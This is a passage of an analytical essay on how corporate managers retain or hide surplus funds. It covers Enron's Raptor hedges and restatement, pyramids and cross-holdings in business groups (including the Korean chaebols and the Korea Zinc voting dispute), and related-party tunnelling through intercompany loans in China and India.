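If the hedged investments lost $200 million, Enron would record the loss and a matching gain on the swaps, leaving its profit unchanged. But Talon could pay only with the stock that Enron had given it. Enron was also entitled to all of Talon's further earnings once LJM2 had taken its return, so any payment on the swaps reduced what Enron would have received later. Enron's shareholders would therefore be $200 million worse off with or without the hedge.

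If Enron's share price had also dropped by 30 percent, the stock in Talon would have been worth $376 million, the cushion would have shrunk to $56 million, and Talon could have covered little more than a quarter of the loss. The hedge worked as long as Enron's shares held up, which was when Enron could most easily have borne the loss itself.

Documents from the time indicate that the parties agreed to many of Talon's swaps in mid-September 2000 but dated them August 3. On that day, shares in Avici Systems, one of the hedged companies, closed at their all-time high of $162.50. By the end of September they had fallen to $95, so the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses. The committee found no direct evidence of why anyone chose August 3. LJM2 had little reason to object because it had already received its money.

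Then both prices fell. In October Enron promised to compensate Talon if Enron's shares dropped below $81, so Enron was now guaranteeing the entity that was supposed to protect it against losses. The promise also undid much of the sale restriction that had justified the 35 percent discount. The third Raptor held shares in New Power, an electricity company that Enron had created, and used them to insure Enron against a fall in the price of those same shares. By March 2001 the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed Enron. Managers pooled the four vehicles and added rights to more than $800 million of Enron stock, and Enron recorded a loss of $36.6 million instead. In September they closed the Raptors, at a cost of $710 million before tax, or $544 million after tax.

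### The restatement

Enron restated its accounts in November 2001. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net income first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Cut in net income | 28 | 133 | 248 | 99 |
| Cut in shareholders' equity | 258 | 391 | 710 | 754 |
| Increase in debt | 711 | 561 | 685 | 628 |

Chewco and JEDI account for $405 million of the $508 million in income cuts and for all of the additional debt. The remaining $103 million comes from the Rhythms SPE, which Andersen admitted it had wrongly accepted as independent.

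Those income figures exclude the Raptors, which had a larger effect on profit. From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1,506 million, excluding the charge for closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculate that it would have earned $429 million without the Raptors. Nearly $1 billion of the difference consists of investment losses that the hedges concealed, and the rest is mainly interest. In the last quarter of 2000, Enron would have reported a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million. The committee concedes that Enron might have limited some of these losses in other ways without the Raptors.

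Enron also reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion when it closed the Raptors. About $1 billion of that corrected a basic error, in which Enron had given the vehicles its stock in return for IOUs and counted the IOUs as new equity.

Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships and Kopper at least $10 million. The Rhythms hedge was wound up in 2000 on terms the committee considered far too generous to LJM1. Fastow and several colleagues had bought into the hedge through a private partnership. His family foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months, and two other employees each received about $1 million on an investment of $5,800. One of them was Ben Glisan, the accountant who led the design of the Raptors on Enron's side.

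### Why the board, the auditor and the footnotes did not stop it

Enron's directors discussed Fastow's conflict of interest before approving LJM, and set up controls to contain it. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer were to approve every deal, and a board committee was to review them once a year. Later the directors heard that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, was also approving each deal.

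Skilling told the committee that he had little or no such role. The accounting chief, Richard Causey, saw his task mainly as checking that the right people had signed. The approval form arrived with its boxes already ticked, and annual reviews reportedly took ten to fifteen minutes. In at least 13 transactions, the people bargaining for Enron reported, directly or through others, to Fastow, who was known to complain when they bargained too hard. McMahon says he told Skilling in March 2000 that he felt pressure to do bad deals. Skilling remembers the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon moved to another job, and nobody told the board.

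A review of what Fastow earned from LJM might have exposed the scheme with little effort. Directors had requested one, and he had told them he spent about three hours a week on LJM. But no one asked how much he had earned until October 2001, after newspapers had begun to write about him.

The controls were also misdirected, because they checked whether Enron was getting a fair price. That is a useful check on a sale, but in the Raptors and many of the year-end deals it was not clear that Enron had sold anything.

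How much the directors knew is in dispute. All 13 whom the Senate subcommittee interviewed rejected the Powers committee's criticism of them, and Winokur testified that they could not fix problems that others had concealed. Their defense is plausible on some points. The board apparently did not know about the third Raptor, the rescue of March 2001 or the repurchases from LJM. In May 2000 Fastow told directors to expect LJM2 to return about 18 percent, and five months later he showed LJM2's investors a figure of 51 percent.

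The directors have a much weaker defense on the accounting. The U.S. Senate subcommittee established that in February 1999 Andersen's partners told the audit committee that some of Enron's practices "push limits" or were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Notes from the meeting that considered the first Raptor read: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." The directors therefore had an accurate description of a hedge that left the economic risk with Enron.

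Andersen charged about $1.3 million to help design the Raptors and then audited the results. It put Enron in its internal "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. In February 2001, 14 of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client and discussed Fastow's conflict of interest at length. Two of them attended an audit committee meeting a week later and, according to the minutes and the directors' recollections, raised none of this.

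In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman called the Powers findings "extremely self-serving" because Enron's board had picked the people who wrote them, and said that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. The complaint about Chewco may be right. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm did not know about the cash collateral, and the committee could not prove otherwise. But the complaint cannot excuse Andersen over the Raptors, because the firm had inside knowledge of them.

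Shareholders could read about LJM in Enron's filings, although much of the press coverage described the partnerships as secret. The filings gave dollar amounts and share counts for many of the deals but left out nearly everything that would have explained them. From mid-2000 the footnotes called LJM "the Related Party" and Fastow "a senior officer". They mentioned that Enron had bought "share-settled options" on its own stock, but not that these would gain value if the stock fell. They reported sales to LJM but omitted the repurchases. Even after months of work with access to Enron's files, the committee could not tell which deals some of the footnotes referred to.

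American rules required Enron to tell shareholders the amount of Fastow's interest "where practicable". Its lawyers reasoned in 2000 that it was not practicable to work out what he had earned because most deals were still open. When the Rhythms deal closed, they reasoned that they had already dealt with it the year before. An internal memo called this timing "fortuitous". Enron also assured investors every quarter that LJM's terms were comparable to those unrelated parties would have agreed to. The accounting standard allows a company to say this only if it can substantiate it, and the committee found no attempt to do so.

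In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an accountant working for Fastow, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked the law firm Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on the deals, to review her warning. The firm agreed with Enron not to question the accounting, and it concluded that no wider investigation was needed. It sent its findings on October 15, the day before Enron announced the $544 million charge.

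### What carries over to surplus

Enron's managers wanted its profit to look higher, the opposite of what a manager wants when shrinking a payout base. If Enron had been required to pay out 80 percent of consolidated net income, its vehicles would have made it pay about $406 million too much between 1997 and 2000. It had little cash to pay that with. The Senate subcommittee quotes an October 2000 presentation in which managers told directors that Enron had "limited cash flow" to service more debt.

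The money that reached Fastow and Kopper is closer to a sheltered resource. It left Enron, managers controlled it, and shareholders could neither see it nor easily get it back. But this was tunnelling, moving value out of a firm to benefit those who control it, and Enron was short of cash.

The way Enron's managers treated the 3 percent rule does carry over to cash-rich vehicles. They started from the required percentage, relabelled a loan to reach it, and gave the "independent" role to a subordinate. A firm that wanted to keep a cash-rich vehicle off its books could do the same, and would probably find it easier. Enron could not find outsiders willing to risk $11 million on Chewco, whereas a small stake in a vehicle full of cash is an attractive investment. Such a vehicle would also have no unpaid debts to expose it, unlike the Raptors.

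The Powers findings are consistent with Kavanagh's defence of SPEs, in which Enron is an exception. The committee examined only the vehicles in Enron's deals with Fastow's and Kopper's partnerships, which were a small part of the total. It saw nothing improper in selling an asset to an SPE if the risk really goes with it. Even LJM made at least one purchase that looks genuine. In June 2000 it bought unused fibre-optic cable from Enron, and industry buyers later took all of it for cash or letters of credit.

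Enron broke the rules with Chewco, but the defence is weaker when it claims that the rules themselves were fine. The committee found that Enron could have lawfully kept some of these debts off its balance sheet if it had structured the deals properly. Had Kopper found $11.5 million of genuine outside equity, Chewco would probably have passed the 3 percent test, and the same $711 million would have stayed out of the accounts lawfully. American standard-setters later replaced that test with one based on who has power over a vehicle and who bears its gains and losses.

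## Pyramids and cross-holdings in business groups

Managers of a business group, a set of legally separate companies under common control, can retain surplus without hiding anything, whereas Enron's managers used vehicles to hide debts and losses. Most groups belong to families, and many are very large. *The structure and formation of business groups* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2010) cites research finding that the 15 biggest family groups controlled more than a fifth of listed corporate assets in eight of nine Asian countries and nine of 13 Western European countries.

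Groups use two ownership patterns that matter to a payout rule. In a pyramid, a controlled firm in turn controls other firms. In a cross-holding, firms own shares in each other, directly or in a circle.

### Firm A pays for firm B

The traditional explanation of pyramids is that they let a family control a firm while holding a smaller share of its profits. A family that owns half of one firm, which owns half of another, controls both but has a claim to only a quarter of the second firm's profits. Almeida and Wolfenzon (2005), in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, found this explanation incomplete, because the family could get the same result by selling shares without votes. They also cite a study of German pyramids in which, for 69 percent of the firms, the controlling shareholder would have had just as much control by holding the shares directly. Their own explanation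 is that the family builds a pyramid to use the first firm's cash.

In their model, a family owns a fraction α of firm A, which holds cash c. The family can then set up firm B, which costs i and later brings in revenue r. The family will control B however it arranges the ownership, and control lets it divert a fraction d of B's revenue to itself. In the simplest version, diversion is free up to a limit that depends on how well the law protects investors. Outside investors know this and pay only for the revenue they expect to receive.

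The family can own B directly. It then has only its own share of A's cash, αc, and sells shares in B to raise whatever else it needs. Or it can have A set up B, which makes a pyramid and gives the family the use of all of c. Its payoffs are:

direct ownership: αc + (r − i)

pyramid: αc + (r − i) + (1 − α)[i − (1 − d)r]

Suppose the family owns 50 percent of A, which has 100 in cash. B costs 80 and brings in 100, of which the family can divert 40 percent.

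| | Direct ownership | Pyramid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family's own money in B | 50 | 0 |
| New outside investors' money in B | 30 | 0 |
| A's money in B | 0 | 80 |
| Revenue the family diverts | 40 | 40 |
| Family ends up with | 70 | 80 |
| A's outside shareholders end up with | 50 | 40 |

With direct ownership, B has 60 left for its shareholders after the diversion, so new investors pay 30 for half of B. The family keeps the other half, worth 30, and the diverted 40. A's outside shareholders keep their 50 of A's cash.

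With the pyramid, A spends 80, has 20 left and gets 60 back from B, so it ends up with 80. The family's half of that is 40, and the family also has the diverted 40. The family's gain of 10 equals the loss to A's outside shareholders.

The family prefers the pyramid when (1 − d)r < i, that is, when the revenue left after diversion is less than the cost of B. In the example, this means the family can divert more than 20 percent of revenue. Below that, B's shares are worth more than they cost, and the family would rather keep them than share them with A's other owners. The model therefore predicts that families will place weak firms in pyramids and hold strong ones directly, and that pyramids will be most common where the law protects investors poorly.

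In an extension of the model, the family also chooses how much to spend on B. Because A's outside shareholders bear part of the cost, a family with enough cash in A will spend past the point where an extra dollar brings in a dollar. Almeida and Wolfenzon note that this is very similar to Jensen's argument about surplus. In the example, the family bears 50 cents of each extra dollar A spends and gets 70 cents of each extra dollar of revenue (40 diverted, plus half of the other 60). The family would therefore keep expanding B until another dollar of spending brought in only about 71 cents, within the range of Jensen's estimates for oil exploration.

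### What a payout rule does to the pyramid

If A had to pay out all of its cash before the family set up B, the pyramid would be impossible. Investors would pay at most 60 for B's shares, and A would have no cash to cover the other 20. This holds for any numbers, because the family wants a pyramid only when B's shares are worth less than B costs, and selling them would then not raise enough to set up B. The family would instead own B directly and end up with 70, and A's outside shareholders would have their 50.

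A partial payout rule is much less effective. If A has to pay out 80 percent, it keeps 20, which is just enough to build the pyramid. The pyramid fails at 81 percent. A puts the 20 into B and sells B's shares for 60. The family gets 40 from the payout and 40 by diversion, and A's outside shareholders get 40, the same amounts as without a payout rule.

This all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that A can control B while owning almost none of it. If A had to keep half of B's shares, it could raise only 30 by selling the rest and would need 50 of its own, so any payout above 50 percent would stop the pyramid.

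The required payout also depends on the base. If the rule applied to cash left after investment, A could set up B first and owe 80 percent of the remaining 20, or 16. If the rule counts only A's profits, B can then retain its own and use them to set up a firm C.

Whether the 80 was surplus depends on whose returns count. B is worth more than it costs, so on a literal reading of Jensen's definition A had a good use for the 80 and a surplus of only 20. But 40 of B's revenue never reaches A, so for A's outside shareholders B turns 80 into 60, and they would consider the whole 100 surplus.

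In the model, investors anticipate the pyramid and buy A's shares only at a lower price, so the family bears the cost itself. The family might therefore gain by promising never to build a pyramid, and a strict payout rule in A's charter would be one way to make the promise credible. But investors would need a lot of foresight. Almeida and Wolfenzon mention the Pesenti family in Italy, whose first firm dates from 1865 and whose pyramid began to form in 1945. They think it unlikely that the investors of 1865 anticipated it.

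### When outside capital is scarce

Pyramids can also fund good projects that nobody else will fund. If A in the example has cash of 30 instead of 100, the family's own share is 15, and investors will still pay at most 60 for B's shares. The total of 75 is less than the 80 that B needs, so the family cannot set up B directly, even though B would return 100. With a pyramid, A puts in all 30 and raises the other 50 by selling five-sixths of B.

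The family ends up with 45 instead of 15, and A's outside shareholders end up with 5 instead of 15. Their combined gain is 20, which is B's value minus its cost. A full payout would have spared the outside shareholders their loss of 10, but it would also have prevented the project.

*Family Business Groups around the World* (Masulis, Pham and Zein, 2009), a study of 28,635 firms in 45 countries, provides the best evidence that this happens in practice. Family groups, especially pyramids, were more common where capital was scarce. Firms in pyramids invested more heavily than firms that families held side by side. Within a pyramid, internal funding, investment and firm value rose from the top of the chain to the bottom. But performance was worse in groups that added cross-holdings or shares with unequal voting rights.

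These correlations do not show whether A's shareholders gain. If value rises down the chain, it is lower at the top, where the losses occur in the model. Some earlier studies found, by contrast, that firms in pyramids were valued less than other firms.

The model also implies that groups can look indispensable in a country with weak investor protection partly because better owners cannot raise money there. Suppose an outside entrepreneur with no money could run B better and earn 120. Investors would expect to receive 60 percent of that, or 72, so they would not put up the 80 that B costs. The family has cash, so it gets to own B and earns 100.

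The Korea Herald's *FTC chief acknowledges role of conglomerates in economic growth* (2026) reports that the head of Korea's antitrust regulator, which polices the country's big business groups, acknowledged their contribution to growth at a parliamentary audit in October. That acknowledgment concerns past growth and leaves open how much capital the groups still need to retain now that Korea is rich.

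### Evidence from Korea's chaebols

Korea's family groups, the chaebols, are unusually easy to study. Since the mid-1990s, the largest have had to report their complete ownership, including stakes in private companies, to the antitrust regulator, the Fair Trade Commission. Almeida and colleagues used these reports for 1998 to 2004 to test the model.

Most chaebol pyramids were shallow, with two or three firms in the chain. A few "central" firms, usually older and larger, held stakes in many others. Firms lower down earned less than those the family held directly. The model predicts this, but tunnelling out of firms where the family's own stake is small would have the same effect.

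To separate the two explanations, Almeida and colleagues looked at firms that joined a group during those years. Firms that were less profitable before joining tended to enter lower in the pyramid, and their position there cannot have caused those earlier low profits. Profitability did not fall in the year after a firm joined a pyramid. Nor did firms lower down pay the smaller dividends one would expect if the family were draining them. This is decent evidence against tunnelling as the main cause of the low profits, although a year is a short time in which to detect it, and other studies of chaebols did find transfers that favoured the family.

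Outside shareholders at the top of a pyramid can lose even without tunnelling. In the example, A's outside shareholders lost 10 only because the family chose A to pay for B. Almeida and colleagues found signs of this in share prices. Central firms traded at a discount to other firms in the same group, and the discount was larger for those that had made more acquisitions. Investors seem to have expected a firm with money and a controlling family to make acquisitions on poor terms.

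The chaebols also tended to put firms bought at a high price relative to book value into pyramids, while the family itself bought those that were cheaper by this measure. The high prices could reflect good prospects rather than overpayment, but then it is strange that the family left those firms to the group's other shareholders.

Families still control chaebols with small stakes. On average they directly own 3.5 percent of their groups, while family members, affiliates and other insiders together hold 61.4 percent, according to Korea's Fair Trade Commission figures reported by 김 (2026) in *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%…공정위 "소유·지배 괴리"*.

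### Two firms that own each other

Cross-holdings can exist without a controlling family. In Japan's *keiretsu*, groups of companies around a common main bank, member firms traditionally held blocks of one another's shares, and each firm's managers had considerable autonomy.

Suppose two firms each have real assets of 100 and each owns 25 percent of the other. If V is the value of one firm, including its stake in the other, then

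V = 100 + 0.25V

so V is about 133. The firms report 267 between them, although the assets are still only 200. Outside shareholders own 75 percent of each firm, and 75 percent of 133 is 100, so what they own is worth the same as before. With stakes of 50 percent, each firm would report 200.

Cross-holdings do change voting control, because the managers of each firm vote a 25 percent block in the other. If they support one another, outsiders need more than 50 of the 75 votes they hold, or more than two-thirds, to replace either set of managers.

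Two firms can create a cross-holding without spending any cash on balance. Suppose each has assets of 100 and owns no shares in the other, and each then pays 25 for new shares in the other. The payments cancel out, but each firm now records total assets of 125, including its investment of 25, and a friendly firm holds 20 percent of its votes. Both firms look better capitalised to a lender than they are, which is closer to Enron's deception than to sheltering surplus.

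Two firms can shelter surplus from a payout rule by buying new shares in each other. Suppose each has a surplus of 100 and must pay out 80 percent of its cash after investment, and the rule counts share purchases as investment but does not count money raised by selling shares. If each firm spends 25 on the other's shares, the cash subject to the rule falls to 75 and the payout falls from 80 to 60. If each then owns a fifth of the other, 12 of each payout goes to the other firm and 48 to outside shareholders. Managers of each firm keep 52 instead of 20. If each firm spent 100 on the other's shares, the payout would fall to zero.

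An income base avoids this, but part of each firm's dividend still goes to the other firm instead of to outsiders. Suppose each of the two firms with 25 percent stakes earns 100 a year from its own business and must pay out 80 percent of its income. Without the cross-holding, outsiders would get 80 from each firm and managers would keep 20.

| What counts as income | Dividend each firm pays | Outsiders get | Managers keep |
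| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's own profit | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Own profit plus dividends received | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Own profit plus a quarter of the other firm's income | 107 | 80 | 20 |

The last row uses the equity method, under which each firm reports an income of 133. This overstates what the firm earned by a third, but the overstatement exactly offsets the quarter of each dividend that goes to the other firm. Basing the payout on each firm's own profit would remove the double counting but cost outsiders 20 a year.

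### Korea Zinc's votes

Cross-holdings traditionally give managers friendly votes, as the guide to Korean law in Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025) explains. Korea Zinc, a large metal smelter, instead created a cross-holding with an opposing shareholder to cancel that shareholder's votes.

Korea Zinc's chairman, Choi Yun-beom, was fighting for control of the company against Young Poong, which owned about 25 percent of it, and Young Poong's ally, the private equity firm MBK Partners. The allies had called a shareholders' meeting for January 23, 2025. Together they held 46.7 percent of the voting rights, according to The Korea Times' *Korea Zinc chairman defends management control by dismissing rival's voting rights* (2025).

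The day before the meeting, Sun Metals Corporation, an Australian unit of Korea Zinc, bought 10.33 percent of Young Poong. Under Korea's Commercial Act, if a company and its subsidiaries own more than 10 percent of another company, the other company cannot vote its shares in the first. Park Ki-deok, Korea Zinc's chief executive, chaired the meeting and refused to count Young Poong's shares, which left the allies with less than a third of the remaining votes. The meeting capped the board at 19 directors, a change that needed a two-thirds majority and would otherwise have failed.

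The sellers, Choi's relatives and a company Choi controlled, received 57.5 billion won (roughly $40 million), according to the Korean journalist 전 (2026) in *영풍 의결권 막은 고려아연 해외 출자, 공정위 심판대로*. Korea Zinc's group used money that it might have paid out to shareholders to buy an asset from the chairman's side, and the purchase took away the largest shareholder's vote. The purpose was to announce the stake at the meeting, so nobody hid debts or surplus. In its defence, Korea Zinc said it was resisting a hostile takeover. Just after the meeting, it called itself "a key national industry corporation" and described the Australian unit as equally committed to protecting the group.

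In March 2025 a court suspended some of the January resolutions. Korea Zinc then had Sun Metals Corporation hand its Young Poong shares to its own parent, Sun Metals Holdings, as a dividend in kind, and it barred Young Poong from voting again at the annual meeting on March 28. The courts have since reached different conclusions about the two meetings:

- **April 2026.** The Supreme Court refused Young Poong's request for an injunction over the March meeting. It was not clear enough that using the holding company was unlawful.
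- **July 2026.** A Seoul court ordered Park to pay Young Poong 100 million won, about $70,000, for blocking its votes in January 2025, as 양 (2026), in *법원 "고려아연, 영풍 의결권 제한은 불법"…박기덕 대표 손해배상 책임 인정*, reported.
- **August 2026.** The Supreme Court upheld a finding that Sun Metals Corporation was not a "subsidiary" under the Commercial Act, because it was not the kind of company most similar to a Korean stock company, according to Lee (2026), in *Supreme Court rules Korea Zinc's SMC-based restriction of Young Poong's voting rights*.
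- **November 2026.** A Seoul court annulled the March 2025 resolutions, including the election of directors.

The November judgment went furthest. According to 전 (2026), in *영풍 의결권 막은 고려아연 주총 결의 취소...최윤범 경영권 방어에 제동*, the court rejected Young Poong's technical arguments about whether a cross-holding existed, but held that a company cannot use the rule to strip an existing shareholder of votes in order to defend its managers' control. Korea Zinc is appealing and argues, according to 이 (2026), in *법원 제동에 고려아연 즉각 항소···영풍 의결권 공방 2라운드*, that courts should apply the 10 percent rule objectively, whatever the motive behind the cross-holding.

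That is a reasonable legal argument, but Enron's accountants could have made the same one about the 3 percent outside-equity threshold for special-purpose entities. A mechanical threshold is predictable, but managers can arrange holdings to fall on whichever side of it they prefer. A test of motive is harder to game but also harder to apply, because every cross-holding affects control to some extent.

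Court delays may matter more than the law to owners trying to enforce a payout rule by replacing the directors. Young Poong won the main lawsuits over both meetings, but Choi's side still held 12 of the 19 board seats in September 2026 (Park 2026, *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*). When the Supreme Court ruled in August, Korea Zinc replied that the decision concerned only the January meeting and that its present board dated from the March one, according to 홍 (2026), in *'SMC 의결권 제한' 원심 유지…영풍·MBK "위법" vs 고려아연 "현재 지배구조와 무관"[종합]*. A court took another ten weeks to annul the March elections, and the appeal could take much longer.

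### Reforms

Japan has relied mainly on disclosure. Since 2018, under its Corporate Governance Code, boards of listed companies have been expected to check every year whether each cross-holding justifies its cost of capital, and to disclose the result. Companies that don't comply have to explain why. Shareholders can use this information to object to cross-holdings, but the managers who benefit from the friendly votes also do the checking.

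Korean competition law directly limits cross-holdings between domestic affiliates of large groups. The number of circular ownership loops fell by 1,202 in 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *현금 대신 주식으로"···대기업 주식보상 약정 66% 급증, 삼성 '최다'*. This figure overstates the change in ownership, because one shareholding can belong to many loops, and selling it breaks all of them.

Korea Zinc's circle is a hard case because of the word "domestic" in the restriction. Korea Zinc owns the Australian holding company, which owns Sun Metals Corporation, and the circle ran from there to Young Poong and back to Korea Zinc. The company has argued that the restriction does not directly cover a foreign firm. In April 2026, Fair Trade Commission investigators sent it a report setting out a suspected evasion of the law. By the end of August, the full commission had yet to decide the case.

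In July 2026 the Commission announced two further changes, according to 김 (2026), in *공정위, 대기업 규율 '고삐'…사익편취·중복상장 기준 손질*. The first affects which companies are covered by its rules against self-dealing by controlling families, which depends on the family's stake. The Commission plans to exclude treasury shares, which a company has bought back from its own investors, when it calculates that stake. If a family owns 19 of a company's 100 shares and the company holds 10 of its own, the family's measured stake would rise from 19 percent to about 21 percent. A company could then no longer lower the measured stake by holding its own shares.

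The other change would raise the minimum stake that a holding company must own in newly listed subsidiaries from 30 percent to 50 percent, the level for unlisted ones. If firm A has to keep 30 percent of firm B, it can sell the rest for 42 and needs 38 of its own cash. If it has to keep 50 percent, it needs 50. Since A starts with 100 in cash, a payout rule would have to take more than 62 percent of that cash to stop the pyramid under the present minimum, but just over 50 percent would be enough under the new one.

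The Commission also wants to fine the heads of groups personally for leaving affiliates out of their ownership reports, and to refer repeated or serious omissions for prosecution (한, *대기업집단 규제 강화···계열사 누락에 총수 직접 책임 묻는다*, August 2026). The other rules depend on those reports, since the Commission cannot measure a stake in a company it does not know belongs to the group.

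## Loans and trades with related parties

A family that controls several companies can move value between them through deals that look like ordinary business. Suppose it owns 30 percent of a listed firm and all of a private affiliate. Every 10 that moves from the listed firm to the affiliate costs the family 3 and brings it 10, so it gains 7 at the other shareholders' expense. The listed firm does not consolidate the affiliate because the family controls the affiliate directly, so deals between the two stay in the listed firm's accounts instead of cancelling out.

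Most of what follows is about value leaving a firm, and that value may or may not be surplus. Guarantees are the exception because they begin as hidden debts.

### What the books show

| What the listed firm does | Its own books | The affiliate's books | What an auditor could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells goods worth 100 for 90 | Sales of 90 | Goods at 90, then a profit of 10 on resale | Other customers pay more |
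| Lends 100 without interest | Cash down 100, receivable up 100 | Cash and debt up 100 | No interest, no repayments, a balance that gets older |
| Guarantees the affiliate's bank loan of 100 | Often just a note | Cash and bank debt up 100 | The borrower is too weak to borrow alone |
| Sells a building worth 100, carried at 60, for 70 | Profit of 10 | Building at 70 | A valuation above the price, or a quick resale |

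The listed firm's books record none of these cases as a transfer to the family. The firm even reports a profit on the building sale, although the sale leaves shareholders 30 worse off. An auditor can check the price of the goods only if someone else buys them too.

If a firm lends 100 to an affiliate without interest and could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, its shareholders lose 8 a year, but the accounts don't record interest the firm chose not to charge. If the affiliate never repays, the loss of 100 appears only when the firm writes off the loan. Under a rule that pays out 80 percent of income, making the loan barely changes the payout base, but the write-off, perhaps years later, cuts the base by 100 and the payout by 80.

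A listed firm's guarantee of an affiliate's bank debt can turn into a loan to the affiliate. If the affiliate defaults, the listed firm pays the bank and is left with a claim on a company that has run out of money. Fisman and Wang (2010), in *Trading Favors within Chinese Business Groups*, describe this happening in China, where the guaranteed loans typically ran for about a year and defaults were common.

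In some related-party deals, the purpose matters more than the price. Korea Zinc's Australian unit bought Young Poong shares from the chairman's side to block votes, so an auditor who confirmed that the price was fair would have missed that purpose.

### China's "other receivables"

Most large Chinese companies belonged to a business group before they went public. According to Fisman and Wang, the group would typically pick one of its strongest firms, strip out the bad assets and list what remained. The rest of the group kept those assets and had trouble raising money from outsiders. The listed firm could raise money, and its controlling shareholder, usually the group, chose most of the board.

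*Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2010) documents how controlling shareholders used loans to take billions of renminbi out of hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The loans were recorded on the balance sheet as "other receivables", money owed to a company for something other than its normal sales. *Protecting the Giant Pandas*, a study of newspaper censorship that uses the same measure, summarizes the earlier results. Borrowers typically repaid neither principal nor interest. From 1996 to 2004, the loans came to 8.1 percent of the listed companies' assets and 15.9 percent of their shareholders' equity. Companies with the most other receivables were significantly more likely to make large losses and become candidates for delisting within two years.

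Some of that link could run the other way, because a failing company may also be bad at collecting what it is owed. But it is hard to see how a company could lend that much for nothing and not suffer. In the censorship study's sample of 269 firms with persistently high balances, other receivables averaged 17 percent of assets, and the average return on assets was minus 2 percent. Firms losing money have no surplus in Jensen's sense, so much of what these controllers took was probably money the companies needed.

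Nobody had to uncover these loans, since the balances were in the published accounts and journalists found them there. One newspaper article in October 2006 named a company whose controlling shareholder and its related parties were holding 389 million yuan of its money. The government had known for years, and it acted in three steps:

- **2001–2003.** The securities regulator asked listed companies to stop lending to their controlling shareholders, and then instructed them to.
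- **2004–2005.** The State Council, China's cabinet, backed the regulator with directives, and the regulator spelled out penalties.
- **2006.** Eight government bodies jointly announced that the practice was criminal, and the authorities began arresting top managers of controlling shareholders who had not settled.

It took this long to crack down partly because state-owned enterprises made up 59 percent of the companies with the worst problems, so a crackdown meant prosecuting government entities. Local newspapers also did little to expose companies in their own provinces. Stories about the loans made up 7.6 percent of their coverage of sample firms based in other provinces, but only 1.4 percent of their coverage of firms in their own.

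Auditors seem to have noticed the loans. *Corporate governance and tunneling* finds less tunnelling in Chinese firms with clean audit opinions, more outside directors and more dispersed ownership. A clean opinion cannot stop a loan, so more likely auditors qualified the accounts of firms that were lending heavily. Institutional investors had no effect of their own, because they picked companies that were already well governed. A qualified opinion is only a warning, however, and the loans continued for years.

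The criminal law seems to have been much more effective. In June 2006, China's legislature made it a crime for controlling shareholders to misappropriate a listed company's funds. China Daily (2007) reported the following March that the regulator and the Shanghai stock exchange were still investigating seven companies, and that the regulator had promised to hand suspects to the police. But according to VoxChina's *Shadow Banking Activities of Non-Financial Firms in China*, the 2006 announcement had largely cleared the loans.

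### After the crackdown

Enforcement may not be the only reason the loans fell. *Ownership, tax and intercorporate loans in China* (2019) looks at how they changed around a 2008 reform that taxed foreign-invested and domestic companies at the same rate. If groups had been using interest-free loans partly to shift profit to companies that paid less tax, the reform would have given them less reason to lend.

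The other possibility is that controllers found a less visible method. *Protecting the Giant Pandas* raises this, having found that articles about the loans became rare after 2009. Trade credit is an obvious candidate. An affiliate buys goods from the listed firm and pays a year late, or never. It still gets free use of the firm's money, but the unpaid bill is recorded in accounts receivable with those of ordinary customers, instead of in "other receivables". A regulator that watched only "other receivables" would think the problem had been solved. To catch the late payments, an auditor would have to sort accounts receivable by customer and compare how long affiliates and outsiders take to pay.

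Companies also kept lending to each other. In *Who gains from credit granted between firms*, He, Lu and Ongena studied 719 loans that Chinese companies announced between 2005 and 2012. On average, the lender's share price fell and the borrower's rose. One of their explanations is that investors took the loan as a sign that the lender had run out of worthwhile projects. If so, the lenders had surplus funds, and their shareholders were disappointed that the money went to another company instead of to them.

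*Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) accepts that Chinese share prices now carry about as much information as American ones, but argues that the market still cannot deter fraud by controlling shareholders. Investors can lower a company's share price in response to its controller's conduct, but they cannot make the controller stop.

### Tracing profits through Indian groups

Researchers studying Indian business groups had no single accounting line, like "other receivables", that captured transfers between companies. Groups could move value through loans, the prices their companies charged each other, or asset sales, and companies did not have to publish consolidated accounts in the 1990s. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) therefore looked for the effect of transfers on profits.

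They first predicted each firm's profit by multiplying its assets by the average return of the other firms in its industry. If a firm has assets of 1,000 and its industry's return rises from 10 to 12 percent, its predicted profit rises by 20. If its actual profit rises by less, some of the money may have gone elsewhere, perhaps to another firm in the group where the family owns more. The data covered 1989 to 1999 and included about 18,600 yearly observations, 7,500 of them from group firms.

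| What tunnelling would imply | What they estimated, per rupee of predicted profit |
| --- | --- |
| Group firms gain less than independent firms when their own industry booms | About 0.75 rupee against 1.05 |
| The shortfall is larger where the family owns less | Each extra percentage point that directors own adds 0.025 rupee |
| Group firms gain when other members' industries boom | 0.011 rupee for each other firm |
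| They gain only from booms at firms where the family owns little | 0.016 rupee, against roughly zero from firms where it owns more |
| The money goes mainly to firms where the family owns most | 0.020 rupee for the top firm in each group, 0.012 for the rest |

A typical group had 15 firms. If one of them had a windfall of 100, about 27 went missing from that firm, and roughly 16 of the 27 turned up elsewhere in the group. The other 11 may have gone to private holding companies outside the database, or the group may have wasted it.

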